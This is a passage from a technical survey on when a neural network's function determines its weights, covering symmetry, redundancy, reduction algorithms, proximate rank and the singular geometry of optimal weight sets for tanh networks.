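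*Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks* (Kurková and Kainen, 1994) covers a wide class of activation functions in networks with one hidden layer. Neruda's *Feed-forward Neural Networks and Minimal Search Space Learning* states the result for bounded, non-constant activation functions that level off at both ends. For networks without redundant hidden units, the network's function determines its weights up to the order of those units if and only if the activation function is neither self-affine nor affinely recursive. Roughly, a self-affine function equals a rescaled copy of itself, as in tanh(z) = −tanh(−z), and an affinely recursive function is a combination of several such copies, like the clipped ReLU. Because tanh is self-affine, the theorem for tanh must also allow sign flips.

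In *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks*, Helmke and Williamson (1992) used a different method to obtain a uniqueness result for almost arbitrary analytic activation functions. They described networks with one input, one output and one hidden layer by rational functions (ratios of polynomials).

### Several hidden layers

In a deeper network, linear independence within one layer is not enough to show that the function determines the weights. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved that under generic conditions the function still determines the number and widths of the layers, and the weights up to exchanges and flips. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, sketch the proof, which again recovers the network from its singularities in the complex plane.

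In the network tanh(tanh(t)), for example, the inner unit has a pole at t₀ = iπ/2 ≈ 1.571i and behaves like 1/(t − t₀) near it. Close to t₀, the inner unit therefore takes infinitely many of the values iπ(m + ½) at which the outer unit has a pole. The whole network has poles at about 1.004i, 1.362i, 1.444i, 1.480i and so on, which accumulate at t₀. A third layer would add poles that accumulate at each of these.

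This nesting determines the network's depth. If we start with the set of all singularities and repeatedly keep only the points at which others accumulate, the number of rounds until the set is empty equals the number of tanh layers. One round is enough for a network with one layer, because its singularities are all isolated poles, and two rounds are required for tanh(tanh(t)).

The points that survive longest are the poles of the first layer, and they determine its weights as before. The weights of the next layer can be found from the reciprocals of the distances between t₀ and the poles near it. In the example, these reciprocals are 1.764, 4.782, 7.896 and 11.026. The gaps between them are 3.018, 3.114 and 3.130, approaching π. If the weight between the two units were 2 instead of 1, the gaps would approach π/2. If the second layer had several units, each would produce its own such sequence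 at t₀.

The difficulty lies in separating the sequences. Fefferman and Markel point out that the odd integers and the even integers together look exactly like a single sequence, the integers. Poles can also cancel when two units in a layer are infinite at the same point. Fefferman kept such overlaps under control with the following conditions, as Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, restate them:

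- all biases are non-zero, and no two in the same layer have the same absolute value;
- all weights are non-zero;
- if two units in a layer of D units receive weights from the same source, the ratio of these weights is not a fraction p/q with 1 ≤ q ≤ 100D².

In a layer of 10 units, the last condition excludes all fractions with denominators up to 10,000, including every ratio with four or fewer decimal places. The excluded parameters have measure zero, but every real number lies within 0.00005 of an excluded ratio. The other two conditions are more restrictive in practice, because they exclude any network with a missing connection or a zero bias. Fefferman's proof needs these conditions, but many of the networks they exclude are identifiable too.

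Vlačić and Bölcskei later removed the unnecessary conditions for tanh, answering a question Fefferman had left open. For the layered networks considered here, the remaining requirements are that every hidden unit has a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero outgoing weight, and that no two units in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. These are Sussmann's conditions, applied to each layer. The theorem also covers networks whose connections skip layers.

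They prove by induction on depth that every such network with one input has a pole, so it cannot output zero everywhere. If there are several inputs, they fix all but one at suitable constants, which then become part of the biases. Their null-net theorem, the criterion about zero-output networks given earlier, then implies that the function determines the weights up to exchanges and flips.

A tanh network that meets the requirements has the fewest hidden units of any tanh network that computes the same function, whatever the depth. This is because any tanh network that fails the requirements has a smaller equivalent that meets them, and all networks that meet them and compute the same function have the same architecture. For example, if an irreducible network with one hidden layer has 100 hidden units, no deeper tanh network can compute exactly the same function with 99.

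In 2019, Vlačić and Bölcskei studied whether a network's function determines its weights when the only networks excluded are those with clones or with units that lack incoming or outgoing weights. Clones are two units in the same layer with identical incoming weights and biases. Some restriction on them is unavoidable because, whatever the activation function, shifting outgoing weight from one clone to the other leaves the network's function unchanged. For a broad class of bounded activation functions, including tanh and the clipped ReLU, they constructed substitutes that are arbitrarily close to the original at every point. In networks of any depth that use these substitutes, the function determines the weights except for the order of the units within each layer.

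Changing tanh by at most a millionth can break its exact symmetry. Flipping a unit can then change the network's function, so the parameters before and after the flip count as different. With moderate weights, however, the outputs remain almost the same. Exact identifiability therefore doesn't guarantee that any realistic measurement could tell two parameters apart.

### Agreement on a small interval

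All these theorems assume that two functions agree at every input, but for tanh networks, agreement on any open set of inputs is enough. Suppose that two networks with one hidden layer and one input agree for x between 0 and 0.001, and let g be their difference. All derivatives of g are zero inside the interval, so its Taylor series around any point there is zero. The series equals g up to the nearest pole, which is at least π/(2b) away, where b is the largest incoming weight in absolute value. So g is also zero at every point within π/(2b) of the interval. Repeating the argument extends the interval by the same amount each time, so g is zero on the whole line.

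In deeper tanh networks the steps can be shorter, but the conclusion holds for any analytic function on a connected space. If the input distribution has positive density on some open set, however small, then K(w) = 0 forces a tanh network to agree with the true function everywhere, so the true parameter set W₀ is exactly the functional equivalence class. This can fail for ReLU networks because a unit such as ReLU(x − 5) is zero for all inputs below 5, so those inputs give no information about it.

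Agreement on finitely many inputs constrains the weights much less than agreement on all inputs. A network with one tanh unit has four weights and biases, so two data points usually leave a two-dimensional surface of parameters that fit both. Vlačić and Bölcskei therefore describe their theorems as a limit on what anyone could identify with complete knowledge of the function, and they do not offer a procedure for finding the weights.

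### Small errors in the function

Even on a whole interval, small errors can matter a great deal. Consider the network

f(x) = 100 tanh(1.0001x) − 100 tanh(x).

This network is irreducible, so its function determines its weights up to eight equivalent settings. Yet its output stays below 0.005 in absolute value for every x, so measurements accurate only to within 0.005 could not distinguish it from a network that outputs zero everywhere. Replacing 100 with a larger number n, and 1.0001 with 1 + 1/n², brings the function closer to zero while the outgoing weights grow without limit.

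Bioli and colleagues show that if the functions of a sequence of one-hidden-layer tanh networks converge on a bounded region to the function of an irreducible network of the same size, their parameters stay bounded. Together with Sussmann's theorem, this implies that the parameters approach the finite set of equivalent settings that produce the limiting function. The result does not cover the zero function, because a two-unit network can compute it only with redundant units.

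This makes recovery stable in principle, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much an error in the function can change the recovered weights. No single estimate could hold for all irreducible parameters, because when two units nearly coincide, moving outgoing weight from one to the other has almost no effect on the function. The closer the units are, the larger the error in the weights can be for a given error in the function.

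## Networks with redundant units

Sussmann's theorem does not cover reducible parameters, whose functional equivalence classes are infinite. Farrugia-Roberts described these classes completely for networks with one hidden tanh layer. Each class is a connected set made up of flat and curved pieces.

### Four kinds of redundancy

With one input and one output, the four reducibility conditions have the following effects.

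| Redundancy | Condition | What can vary | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero outgoing weight | aᵢ = 0 | bᵢ and cᵢ | aᵢ = 0 |
| Zero incoming weight | bᵢ = 0 | aᵢ, cᵢ and d | d + aᵢ tanh(cᵢ) |
| Duplicates | (bᵢ, cᵢ) = (bⱼ, cⱼ) | aᵢ and aⱼ | aᵢ + aⱼ |
| Mirror images | (bᵢ, cᵢ) = −(bⱼ, cⱼ) | aᵢ and aⱼ | aᵢ − aⱼ |

If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, the possible values of its incoming weight and bias fill a plane, or a space of n + 1 dimensions if the network has n inputs.

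If a unit is constant because its incoming weight is zero, d can compensate for changes in aᵢ and cᵢ. For example, aᵢ = 4, cᵢ = 0.5 and d = 0.5 give a total constant aᵢ tanh(cᵢ) + d of 2.3485, and so do aᵢ = 2, cᵢ = 1 and d = 0.8253. All the values of aᵢ, cᵢ and d that give the same total form a curved two-dimensional surface.

For duplicates, outgoing weights of 2 and 3 have the same effect as 1,000 and −995, so equivalent parameters can be arbitrarily far apart.

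If the network has several outputs, each aᵢ becomes a list of weights, one per output. A unit's incoming weights are free only if its weight to every output is zero. Duplicate units can redistribute their combined weight to each output separately, as long as the total for that output stays the same.

Zero, constant and duplicate units can occur in any feedforward layer, as Farrugia-Roberts points out, but merging mirror images depends on the activation function. Other functions bring redundancies of their own. The softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), satisfies softplus(z) − softplus(−z) = z, so

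2 softplus(x) − 2 softplus(−x) − softplus(2x) + softplus(−2x) = 2x − 2x = 0.

Together, these four units contribute nothing, although no two of them could merge into one. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) derive this relation in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists groups of this linear kind among parameter symmetries.

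### Reducing a three-unit network

To find out whether two parameters are equivalent, Farrugia-Roberts reduces each to a standard form and compares the results. The algorithm has three stages:

1. While any unit is redundant, remove it or merge it with another, and set its three weights to zero. The result is a blank unit, (0, 0, 0).
2. Flip every remaining unit whose incoming weight is negative.
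3. Sort the units by incoming weight, largest first, and use the bias to break ties. Blank units go last.

Suppose a network has output bias 0.5 and three hidden units with (output weight, input weight, bias) equal to (2, 1, 1), (3, −1, −1) and (4, 0, 0.5). The third unit is constant because its input weight is zero. The first two units have input weights and biases that are negatives of each other.

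| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1, 1) | (3, −1, −1) | (4, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Absorb the constant into d | (2, 1, 1) | (3, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0) | 2.3485 |
| Merge unit 1 into unit 2 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0) | 2.3485 |
| Flip unit 2 | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 2.3485 |
| Sort | (−1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2.3485 |

All five rows compute 2.3485 − tanh(x + 1). At x = 0, for example, each gives 1.5869. Merging unit 2 into unit 1 instead would have produced (−1, 1, 1) immediately and led to the same final row. A network that looks very different also reduces to that row. Its units are (0, 7, −2), (−0.4, 1, 1) and (0.6, −1, −1), and its output bias is 2.3485.

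The removal stage has to repeat because one merger can create another redundancy. If the first two units had been (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, −1), merging them would have left a unit with outgoing weight zero, which the next pass would remove.

After the removal stage, the non-blank units form an irreducible network. By Sussmann's theorem, two equivalent parameters must therefore have the same non-blank units at this point, up to order and sign. Flipping then removes the differences in sign, and sorting removes the differences in order.

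The number of active units left at the end is the smallest number of hidden units that can compute the function. Farrugia-Roberts calls this number the rank of the parameter, and the example has rank 1. The name comes from linear algebra, since a linear network without biases needs as many hidden units as the rank of the matrix it computes. To find the rank, a computer can drop the constant units, make the incoming weights positive, sort the units so that duplicates are adjacent, add up the outgoing weights in each group, and count the nonzero totals. This takes time proportional to h log h, which is fast even for wide layers.

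### Running the algorithm backwards

The algorithm reduces every parameter in an equivalence class to the same standard form, so reversing it in every possible way recovers the whole class. Suppose the standard form has r active units (αⱼ, βⱼ, γⱼ) and output bias δ. To build an equivalent network with h units, choose a sign σᵢ = ±1 for each unit and divide the units into groups of three types.

- **Constant units.** This group may be empty. Its members all have bᵢ = 0, and d + Σ aᵢ tanh(cᵢ) = δ.
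- **Copies of active unit j.** There is one such group for each j, with at least one member. Every member has σᵢ(bᵢ, cᵢ) = (βⱼ, γⱼ), and Σ σᵢaᵢ = αⱼ.
- **Cancelling units.** There may be any number of these groups, including none. Within each group, σᵢ(bᵢ, cᵢ) is the same for all members but otherwise arbitrary, and Σ σᵢaᵢ = 0.

Each sum runs over the members of one group. A unit with zero outgoing weight counts as a cancelling group with a single member.

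Every choice of signs and groups gives one piece of the equivalence class, and Farrugia-Roberts proves that the class is exactly the union of these pieces. For the function 2.3485 − tanh(x + 1), three hidden units allow seven arrangements, apart from order and sign:

| Arrangement of the three units | Dimension of the piece |
|---|---|
| Three copies | 2 |
| Two copies, one constant unit | 3 |
| Two copies, one unit with zero outgoing weight | 3 |
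| One copy, two constant units | 4 |
| One copy, one constant unit, one with zero outgoing weight | 4 |
| One copy, two units with zero outgoing weight | 4 |
| One copy, a cancelling pair | 3 |

The starting network above belongs to the second row and lies on a three-dimensional piece. One dimension comes from trading outgoing weight between the mirror-image units, and the other two come from the constant unit. Some other networks that compute the same function with the same number of units lie on four-dimensional pieces. The whole parameter space has ten dimensions, so even the largest pieces have zero volume.

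Pieces can also intersect. Shifting outgoing weight between two duplicate units, while keeping the sum fixed, traces out a line. At the point where one unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight and bias become free, so the line meets a plane. If the parameter is irreducible, there are no spare units, so every group has exactly one member and each piece is a single point.

### One spare unit connects the class

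The eight two-unit settings that compute 0.5 + 2 tanh(x + 1) − tanh(3x − 2) are isolated points in parameter space. After one redundant unit is added, continuous paths connect all eight, and the network computes the same function at every point on these paths.

The following three straight segments move unit 1 into the blank unit's slot, while unit 2 stays at (−1, 3, −2).

| Point on the path | Unit 1 | Unit 3 |
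|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Unit 3 has acquired the incoming weight and bias | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| The outgoing weight has moved across | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
| Unit 1 is blank | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 1) |

During the first and last segments, the unit that changes has outgoing weight zero. During the middle segment, the two units are duplicates whose outgoing weights always add up to 2. The function therefore stays the same throughout.

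Moving unit 2 into the empty slot 1, and then unit 3 into slot 2, completes an exchange of the two original units. Moving a unit into the empty slot with its signs reversed, and then back without reversing them again, flips it. An exchange takes nine segments this way, and a flip takes six.

These moves prove that every reducible class is path-connected, because they replace each jump in the algorithm with a continuous path. Removing or merging a redundant unit takes one or two straight segments that stay inside the class. Since the parameter is reducible, this produces at least one blank unit, which makes the flips and exchanges of the later stages possible. Every parameter in the class therefore has a path to the standard form, so any two parameters are connected through it.

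Such a path can be very long in a wide network, but Farrugia-Roberts proves that seven segments are enough if at least half the units are unnecessary, that is, if the rank is at most h/2. The path from w to w′ alternates between two kinds of change:

1. Shift outgoing weights and the output bias until every redundant unit of w has outgoing weight zero.
2. Give some of these idle units the incoming weights and biases of active ones, so that they can serve as temporary storage.
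3. Move the outgoing weights into storage.
4. Set the incoming weights and biases of the units that must be active after reducing w′.
5. Move the outgoing weights to those units.
6. Give the idle units the incoming weights and biases they have in w′.
7. Spread the outgoing weights and the output bias as in w′.

The even-numbered steps change only units with outgoing weight zero, so they leave the function unchanged. In the odd-numbered steps, the incoming weights and biases stay fixed, and the output depends linearly on the parameters that change. Every point on such a segment therefore computes the same function if its two ends do. The condition on the rank ensures that there are enough spare units to move all the active units at once. If 50 units are enough to compute the function, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent settings of a 100-unit network.

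The loss is constant along these paths because the function does not change. However, these paths do not fully explain the low-loss paths that researchers have found between separately trained networks. According to Farrugia-Roberts, Garipov and colleagues observed in 2018 that the function does change along the paths between trained networks.

### Adding a unit to a smaller network

The same sets appear when one starts with a small network and asks how to add a unit without changing its function. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, found three ways to do this for an irreducible tanh network with n inputs and one output:

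- add a unit with outgoing weight zero, which leaves n + 1 numbers free;
- add a constant unit and adjust the output bias, which leaves two numbers free;
- split an existing unit with outgoing weight a into two with the same incoming weights and bias and with outgoing weights λa and (1 − λ)a, which leaves only λ free.

Exchanging units and flipping signs in these networks gives all the others, including those with mirror-image units. Redundancy also affects training, because splitting a unit preserves critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Suppose the smaller network is at a critical point and one unit is split into two copies, which keep its incoming weights and have λ and 1 − λ times its outgoing weight. The derivative with respect to each copy's outgoing weight is the same as for the original unit, which is zero. The derivatives with respect to the copies' incoming weights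 are λ and 1 − λ times the original ones, so they are also zero. Every network on this line of splits, whatever the value of λ, is therefore a critical point of the larger network's loss.

If a unit is added with outgoing weight zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight depends on what the unit computes, and is usually not zero. It is zero if the incoming weights are all zero, because the unit then acts like an output bias. Networks with the same function, and so the same loss, can therefore have different gradients, and training may stall at one and move away from another. Fukumizu and Amari use this to prove that the critical points with zero incoming and outgoing weights are always saddle points, from which the loss can fall as well as rise.

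Splitting a unit can create local minima. Suppose the smaller network is at a local minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Pushing the two copies' incoming weights apart changes the loss at second order, by an amount proportional to λ(1 − λ) times a quadratic expression that depends on the data and the smaller network but not on λ. If this expression is positive in every direction, the split networks with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima, and the rest of the line consists of saddle points. If it is negative in every direction, the local minima are outside that interval. If its sign depends on the direction, the whole line consists of saddle points.

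Fukumizu and Amari confirmed this in a simulation with one input and two logistic units. They trained a one-unit network, split its unit equally, and evaluated the loss at a million random points nearby. Every point had a higher loss than the split network, even though the two-unit architecture could fit the data much better.

In another simulation, with two inputs and three tanh units, training began near a split two-unit network. The error barely fell for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped steeply. Fukumizu and Amari attribute such plateaus to noise from training on one example at a time, which makes the parameter wander along the segment of local minima until it reaches the saddle points. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) calls the attracting segments plateau saddles, because training can escape from other points on the same line.

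These simulations show that plateaus of this kind exist, but not that they are common in large networks. The quadratic expression must have the same sign in every direction, and there are more directions when the network has more inputs. Even in the simulation with two inputs, the expression often took both signs.

For ReLU networks, *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019) proves that adding units that are inactive on the training data always turns a minimum into another minimum. Small changes to such units leave them inactive, so the training loss stays the same.

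### Counting the pieces

Şimşek and colleagues extended this approach to any number of added units. They considered networks without biases and activation functions without special relations such as oddness, so the only redundancies are copies and cancelling groups. An irreducible two-unit network then expands into 12 flat pieces in the parameter space of three-unit networks. In six of them, one unit has outgoing weight zero, and in the other six, two units are copies of the same original. An irreducible three-unit network expands into 60 pieces in the four-unit space, 24 of the first kind and 36 of the second. Tanh networks with biases have more pieces, because they also allow sign flips and constant units.

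In general, the number of ways to distribute m units among r originals, so that each original has at least one copy, is

G(r, m) = Σᵢ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) iᵐ, with i running from 1 to r,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from r. The total number of pieces, T(r, m), also includes the arrangements with cancelling groups.

If a network needs r units to fit the data perfectly and has only one such solution up to reordering, T(r, m) is the number of pieces that make up the set of perfect solutions at width m. Splitting units at a critical point of a network with r − 1 units creates G(r − 1, m) pieces containing only imperfect critical points. The ratio of G(r − 1, m) to T(r, m) is about 6.6 for r = 30 and m = 31, and it falls towards zero as m grows. Şimşek and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why networks with many spare units are easier to train.

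They also trained networks on data from a four-unit network. With five units, only some of 50 random starts reached a perfect fit, while networks with 45 units did so consistently. The wider network was expected to succeed more often, but the counts of perfect and critical pieces do not fully explain the failures. For r = 4 and m = 5, the perfect solutions form 360 pieces, while each critical point of a three-unit network produces only 150 critical pieces. The critical pieces would outnumber the perfect ones only if the smaller networks had several different critical points. The number of pieces also does not determine how often training approaches them.

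Şimşek and colleagues also trained 50 ten-unit networks on data from a four-unit network, using an activation function that has no special relations. All reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden units was either a copy of one of the original four or part of a group whose outgoing weights cancelled. Thirty-four units had outgoing weight zero, and 54 belonged to cancelling pairs. This is strong evidence that training can find reducible parameters, but the data favoured them. They also prove that, for activation functions like this one, a network that matches the four-unit network on all inputs must have this structure. Noisy data from a more complicated source would not require this structure.

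For deeper networks, Şimşek and colleagues show that one extra unit in every hidden layer is enough to connect all the reordered copies of a perfect solution.

### Measuring near-redundancy

Farrugia-Roberts defines the proximate rank of a parameter as the lowest rank reachable by changing each weight and bias by at most ε. This measures how close the network is to being reducible.

Checking whether any reducible parameter lies within this range is easy. It only requires looking for an outgoing or incoming weight no larger than ε in magnitude, or for two units whose incoming weights and biases differ by at most 2ε, if necessary after a flip. Finding out how many units could be removed at once is hard. Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most a given number is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm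 finds one efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

The hard part is choosing which units to merge. Each unit corresponds to a point (bᵢ, cᵢ) in the plane. Units can merge if their points fit into a square of side 2ε, because each point can then move to the centre without changing either coordinate by more than ε. Merging the units into as few groups as possible therefore means covering all the points with as few squares as possible. Farrugia-Roberts shows that this covering problem can encode any Boolean satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

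Without biases, the points lie on a line and are easy to cover. The proximate rank is still hard to compute, because groups of merged units may have outgoing weights that nearly cancel. Finding the best groups can be as hard as subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

A fast method from Farrugia-Roberts can still give an upper bound on the proximate rank. It goes through the units one by one and adds each to an existing group if it lies within ε of that group's first member. The running time is at most proportional to h², but the bound can be too high. For example, take ε = 0.1 and the units (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1.15, 1). Their incoming weights differ by 0.15, so the method puts them in separate groups and gives a bound of 2. Moving both incoming weights to 1.075 would merge the units, so the proximate rank is 1.

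A low result from this method therefore proves that a much smaller network is nearby, but a high result does not rule one out. The hardness theorem concerns the worst case, and its proof uses specially constructed weights. Farrugia-Roberts points out that trained networks may be much easier to analyse, just as simple clustering methods often work well on problems that are NP-complete in general.

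Even an exact value would need careful interpretation, because equivalent parameters can have different proximate ranks. An example adapted from Farrugia-Roberts uses ε = 0.1 and two networks that both compute 0.2 tanh(0.2x). The first network has units (0.2, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Changing them to (0.1, 0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0) makes them cancel, so the proximate rank is 0. In the second network, the second unit is instead (0, 0.5, 0). Its incoming weight is too far from 0.2 for the units to merge, so the proximate rank is 1. Equivalent irreducible parameters always have the same proximate rank, because exchanges and flips preserve the relevant distances.

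Low proximate rank guarantees a good approximation by a smaller network only if ε is small enough given the size of the outgoing weights. For example, the network 100 tanh(1.15x) − 100 tanh(x) has proximate rank 0 at ε = 0.1, since changing both incoming weights to 1.075 makes the units cancel, but the original network's output reaches about 6.2.

A small network may approximate a large one well without having similar weights, especially if they need to agree only on realistic inputs. Researchers don't yet know how much of the compressibility of trained networks comes from nearby reducible parameters. Farrugia-Roberts cites one encouraging result from a 2021 paper by Casper and colleagues, who found many units with weak or strongly correlated outputs in trained networks and could remove or merge them with little loss of performance.

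## The set of optimal weights as an analytic variety with singular points

If inputs can fall anywhere and a tanh network can represent the true function, its true parameter set W₀ is a functional equivalence class, meaning the set of all parameters that compute the same function. W₀ can therefore consist of intersecting pieces. Where they intersect, W₀ is very different from the single minimum of the loss that classical statistics assumes.

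### The cross ab = 0

The smallest example is one tanh unit without biases, f(x) = a tanh(bx), when the true function is zero everywhere. Then

K(a, b) = ½a² E[tanh²(bx)],

which is zero exactly when a = 0 or b = 0. W₀ is therefore the set ab = 0, which consists of the two coordinate axes and has the shape of a cross.

Near any point of the cross other than the origin, W₀ looks like a straight line, so these points are smooth. At the origin four arms meet, and W₀ does not look like a smooth curve at any magnification. The origin is therefore the only singular point of W₀.

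K is also much flatter at the origin than at (1, 0). For small b, K is about ½a²b²E[x²]. If E[x²] = 1, a step of 0.1 from (1, 0) across the arm raises K to about 0.005. A diagonal step of the same length from the origin raises it to 0.0000125, 400 times less.

### Analytic functions and their zeros

Polynomials and tanh are analytic because each equals a convergent power series near every point, but ReLU is not, because no power series can reproduce its kink at zero. An analytic variety is a set that, near each of its points, consists of the common zeros of finitely many analytic functions. Examples include the cross and the curve y² = x³, which has a sharp point at the origin.

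The zero set of an analytic function on a connected region is either the whole region or a set of zero volume, and near each point it consists of finitely many smooth pieces. Smoothness alone does not restrict the zero set this way, since every closed set is the zero set of some smooth function.

For a tanh network, f(x, w) is analytic in w for every input x. K is the average of ½(f(x, w) − f(x, w₀))² over inputs, and it is analytic if the power series for all inputs converge on a common region. Watanabe assumes this explicitly in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* (1999). The assumption holds for tanh networks with bounded inputs but can fail with Gaussian inputs, because the series for tanh(bx) around b = 0 converges only when |b| < π/(2|x|), and this range shrinks to zero as |x| grows. W₀ is an analytic variety even then, because it is the set of w that satisfy f(x,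 w) = f(x, w₀) for every x, and near any point finitely many of these equations imply the rest.

Watanabe's own example has two units, a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx), and again a true function of zero. The power series in x is

(ab + cd)x − ⅓(ab³ + cd³)x³ + …,

and every coefficient must vanish. The first two equations are enough. If ab = −cd, the second becomes ab(b² − d²) = 0, so either ab = cd = 0 or b = ±d, and in both cases all later coefficients are zero too. W₀ therefore consists of six planes in four-dimensional space:

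- four on which each unit has a zero weight: a = c = 0, a = d = 0, b = c = 0 and b = d = 0;
- two on which the units cancel: b = d with a = −c, and b = −d with a = c.

All six planes pass through the origin, the point that determines this model's learning coefficient. Some pairs intersect in a line, such as a = c = 0 and a = d = 0, while others, such as a = c = 0 and b = d = 0, meet only at the origin.

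Watanabe writes that W₀ in a non-identifiable model is "in general" a set with singular points, but there are exceptions. Murfet and colleagues call a model minimally singular if, in suitable coordinates near each true parameter, K is a sum of d′ squares with positive coefficients, where d′ is smaller than the number of parameters d. W₀ is then a smooth surface of dimension d − d′. Linear regression with its slope written as u + v is an example. Its W₀ is a straight line in the (u, v) plane, so it has a flat direction but no singular points.

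### Truths that need every unit, and truths that do not

If all h hidden units of a tanh network with one hidden layer are necessary to represent the true function, then W₀ consists of 2ʰ·h! points, by Sussmann's theorem. For example, if the true function is 2 tanh(x) and the model is a tanh(bx), W₀ contains only (a, b) = (2, 1) and (−2, −1). K has a nondegenerate minimum at each of these points, so the model is locally regular although it is not strictly identifiable.

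If fewer than h hidden units are enough to represent the true function, the set W₀ of optimal weights has positive dimension and its branches cross. For example, a line on which two units are duplicates meets a plane on which one of them contributes nothing to the output.

With finite data, the division between these cases is less sharp. The function 0.1 tanh(0.1x) needs one unit, so W₀ has just two points. Yet the parameter (0.05, 0.2) gives almost the same function, differing by less than 0.0001 at x = 1. For small weights, K is about ½(ab − 0.01)²E[x²], which is nearly zero along the hyperbola ab = 0.01. As the true function shrinks towards zero, the hyperbola approaches the cross ab = 0. K still has a bowl around each of the two true parameters, but detecting it takes a great deal of data.

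### Fukumizu's theorem

The bowls exist because the Fisher information matrix is invertible at irreducible parameters. In *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu stated that if the input density is continuous and positive everywhere, the matrix for a network with one hidden layer of logistic units is singular exactly when the parameter is reducible. Fukumizu's full proof appeared in 1996. The theorem also holds for tanh units.

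One direction is easy because each redundancy makes the derivatives of f linearly dependent, as in the earlier examples of duplicate and constant units. If aᵢ = 0, the derivatives with respect to bᵢ and cᵢ are zero.

The converse again uses poles in the complex plane. Take one input and tanh units, and suppose that at an irreducible parameter

κ + Σᵢ [αᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ) + aᵢ(βᵢx + γᵢ) tanh′(bᵢx + cᵢ)] = 0 for all x,

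with real coefficients. Since tanh′ = 1 − tanh², it has a double pole wherever tanh has a simple one. As in the proof of Sussmann's lemma, some pole p belongs to one unit alone. No other term can cancel the double pole at p, and aᵢ is not zero, so βᵢp + γᵢ = 0. But p is not a real number, while βᵢ and γᵢ are, so both must be zero. The remaining simple pole then forces αᵢ = 0. Removing this unit and repeating the argument shows that all the coefficients are zero. For several inputs, Fukumizu applies the same idea along several lines through the input space.

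Fukumizu needed the theorem for a method that chooses training inputs using the inverse of the matrix. To keep the matrix invertible, the method deletes or merges units during training whenever the mean square change in the output would be less than a threshold proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples.

The set of reducible parameters is fixed, whereas W₀ depends on the truth. W₀ lies entirely outside the reducible set if representing the truth requires every unit, and entirely inside it otherwise. The matrix can be singular at a regular point of W₀. On the arm b = 0 of the cross, the matrix is diagonal with entries 0 and a²E[x²], so it is singular along the whole arm, but W₀ has a singular point only at the origin, where the second entry also vanishes.

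In deeper tanh networks, W₀ is still finite if the true parameter meets the conditions of Vlačić and Bölcskei's theorem. Finiteness does not guarantee that the matrix is invertible at every point. In the toy model t³x, for example, the function determines t, but its derivative with respect to t is zero at t = 0. Such parameters must be exceptional, because if the matrix were singular throughout an open region, that region would contain curves of equivalent parameters.

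### Singular points among the functions

The functions an architecture can compute also form a geometric object, often called its neuromanifold, which can have its own singular points. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) stress in *Learning on a Razor's Edge* that these differ from the singularities in weight space, and that neither kind implies the other.

When the true function is zero, the models f(x) = abx and f(x) = a tanh(bx) have the same set of optimal weights, the cross ab = 0, which is singular at the origin. The functions abx form a straight line, which is smooth at zero, but the functions a tanh(bx) form a two-dimensional set that is singular there. Starting from a = 0, a small change in a moves the function in the direction tanh(bx), and different positive values of b give linearly independent directions. A smooth surface has only two independent directions at each point.

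The opposite case also occurs. Shahverdi and colleagues use the curve that sends a number t to the point (t² − 1, t(t² − 1)) in the plane. The derivative of this map is never zero, so the parametrization is regular everywhere, but the curve passes through the origin twice, at t = −1 and t = 1, in different directions. If points on the curve represent functions, the function at the origin is a singular point, called a node, even though its two parameters are isolated and regular.

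### Polynomial activation functions

Shahverdi and colleagues study networks without biases whose activation function is a polynomial. The functions such a network can compute all lie in a finite-dimensional space of polynomials, so algebraic geometry applies. For multilayer perceptrons, the fully connected networks considered so far, they prove that almost every one of these functions is produced by only finitely many parameter settings if the activation function is a generic polynomial of sufficiently high degree and the network has at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer.

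A single unit aσ(bx) shows how adding a second term to a polynomial activation removes a continuous symmetry. If σ(z) = zʳ, multiplying b by t and a by t⁻ʳ leaves the unit's output unchanged for every nonzero t. If σ(z) = zʳ + zˢ, the same change multiplies the second term by tˢ⁻ʳ, and only finitely many values of t preserve both terms. For hidden layers of ten units, the proof requires a degree above 14,400 with one layer and about 4 × 10¹⁶ with two, although Shahverdi and colleagues consider the bound very loose.

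They also prove that subnetworks, in which some hidden units have only zero outgoing weights, compute singular functions under certain conditions on the widths and the activation function. The argument resembles the one for the model *a* tanh(*bx*). The incoming weights of such a unit can vary without changing the function, and each choice gives a new direction in which the function moves when an outgoing weight becomes non-zero. Together these directions span more dimensions than the neuromanifold has.

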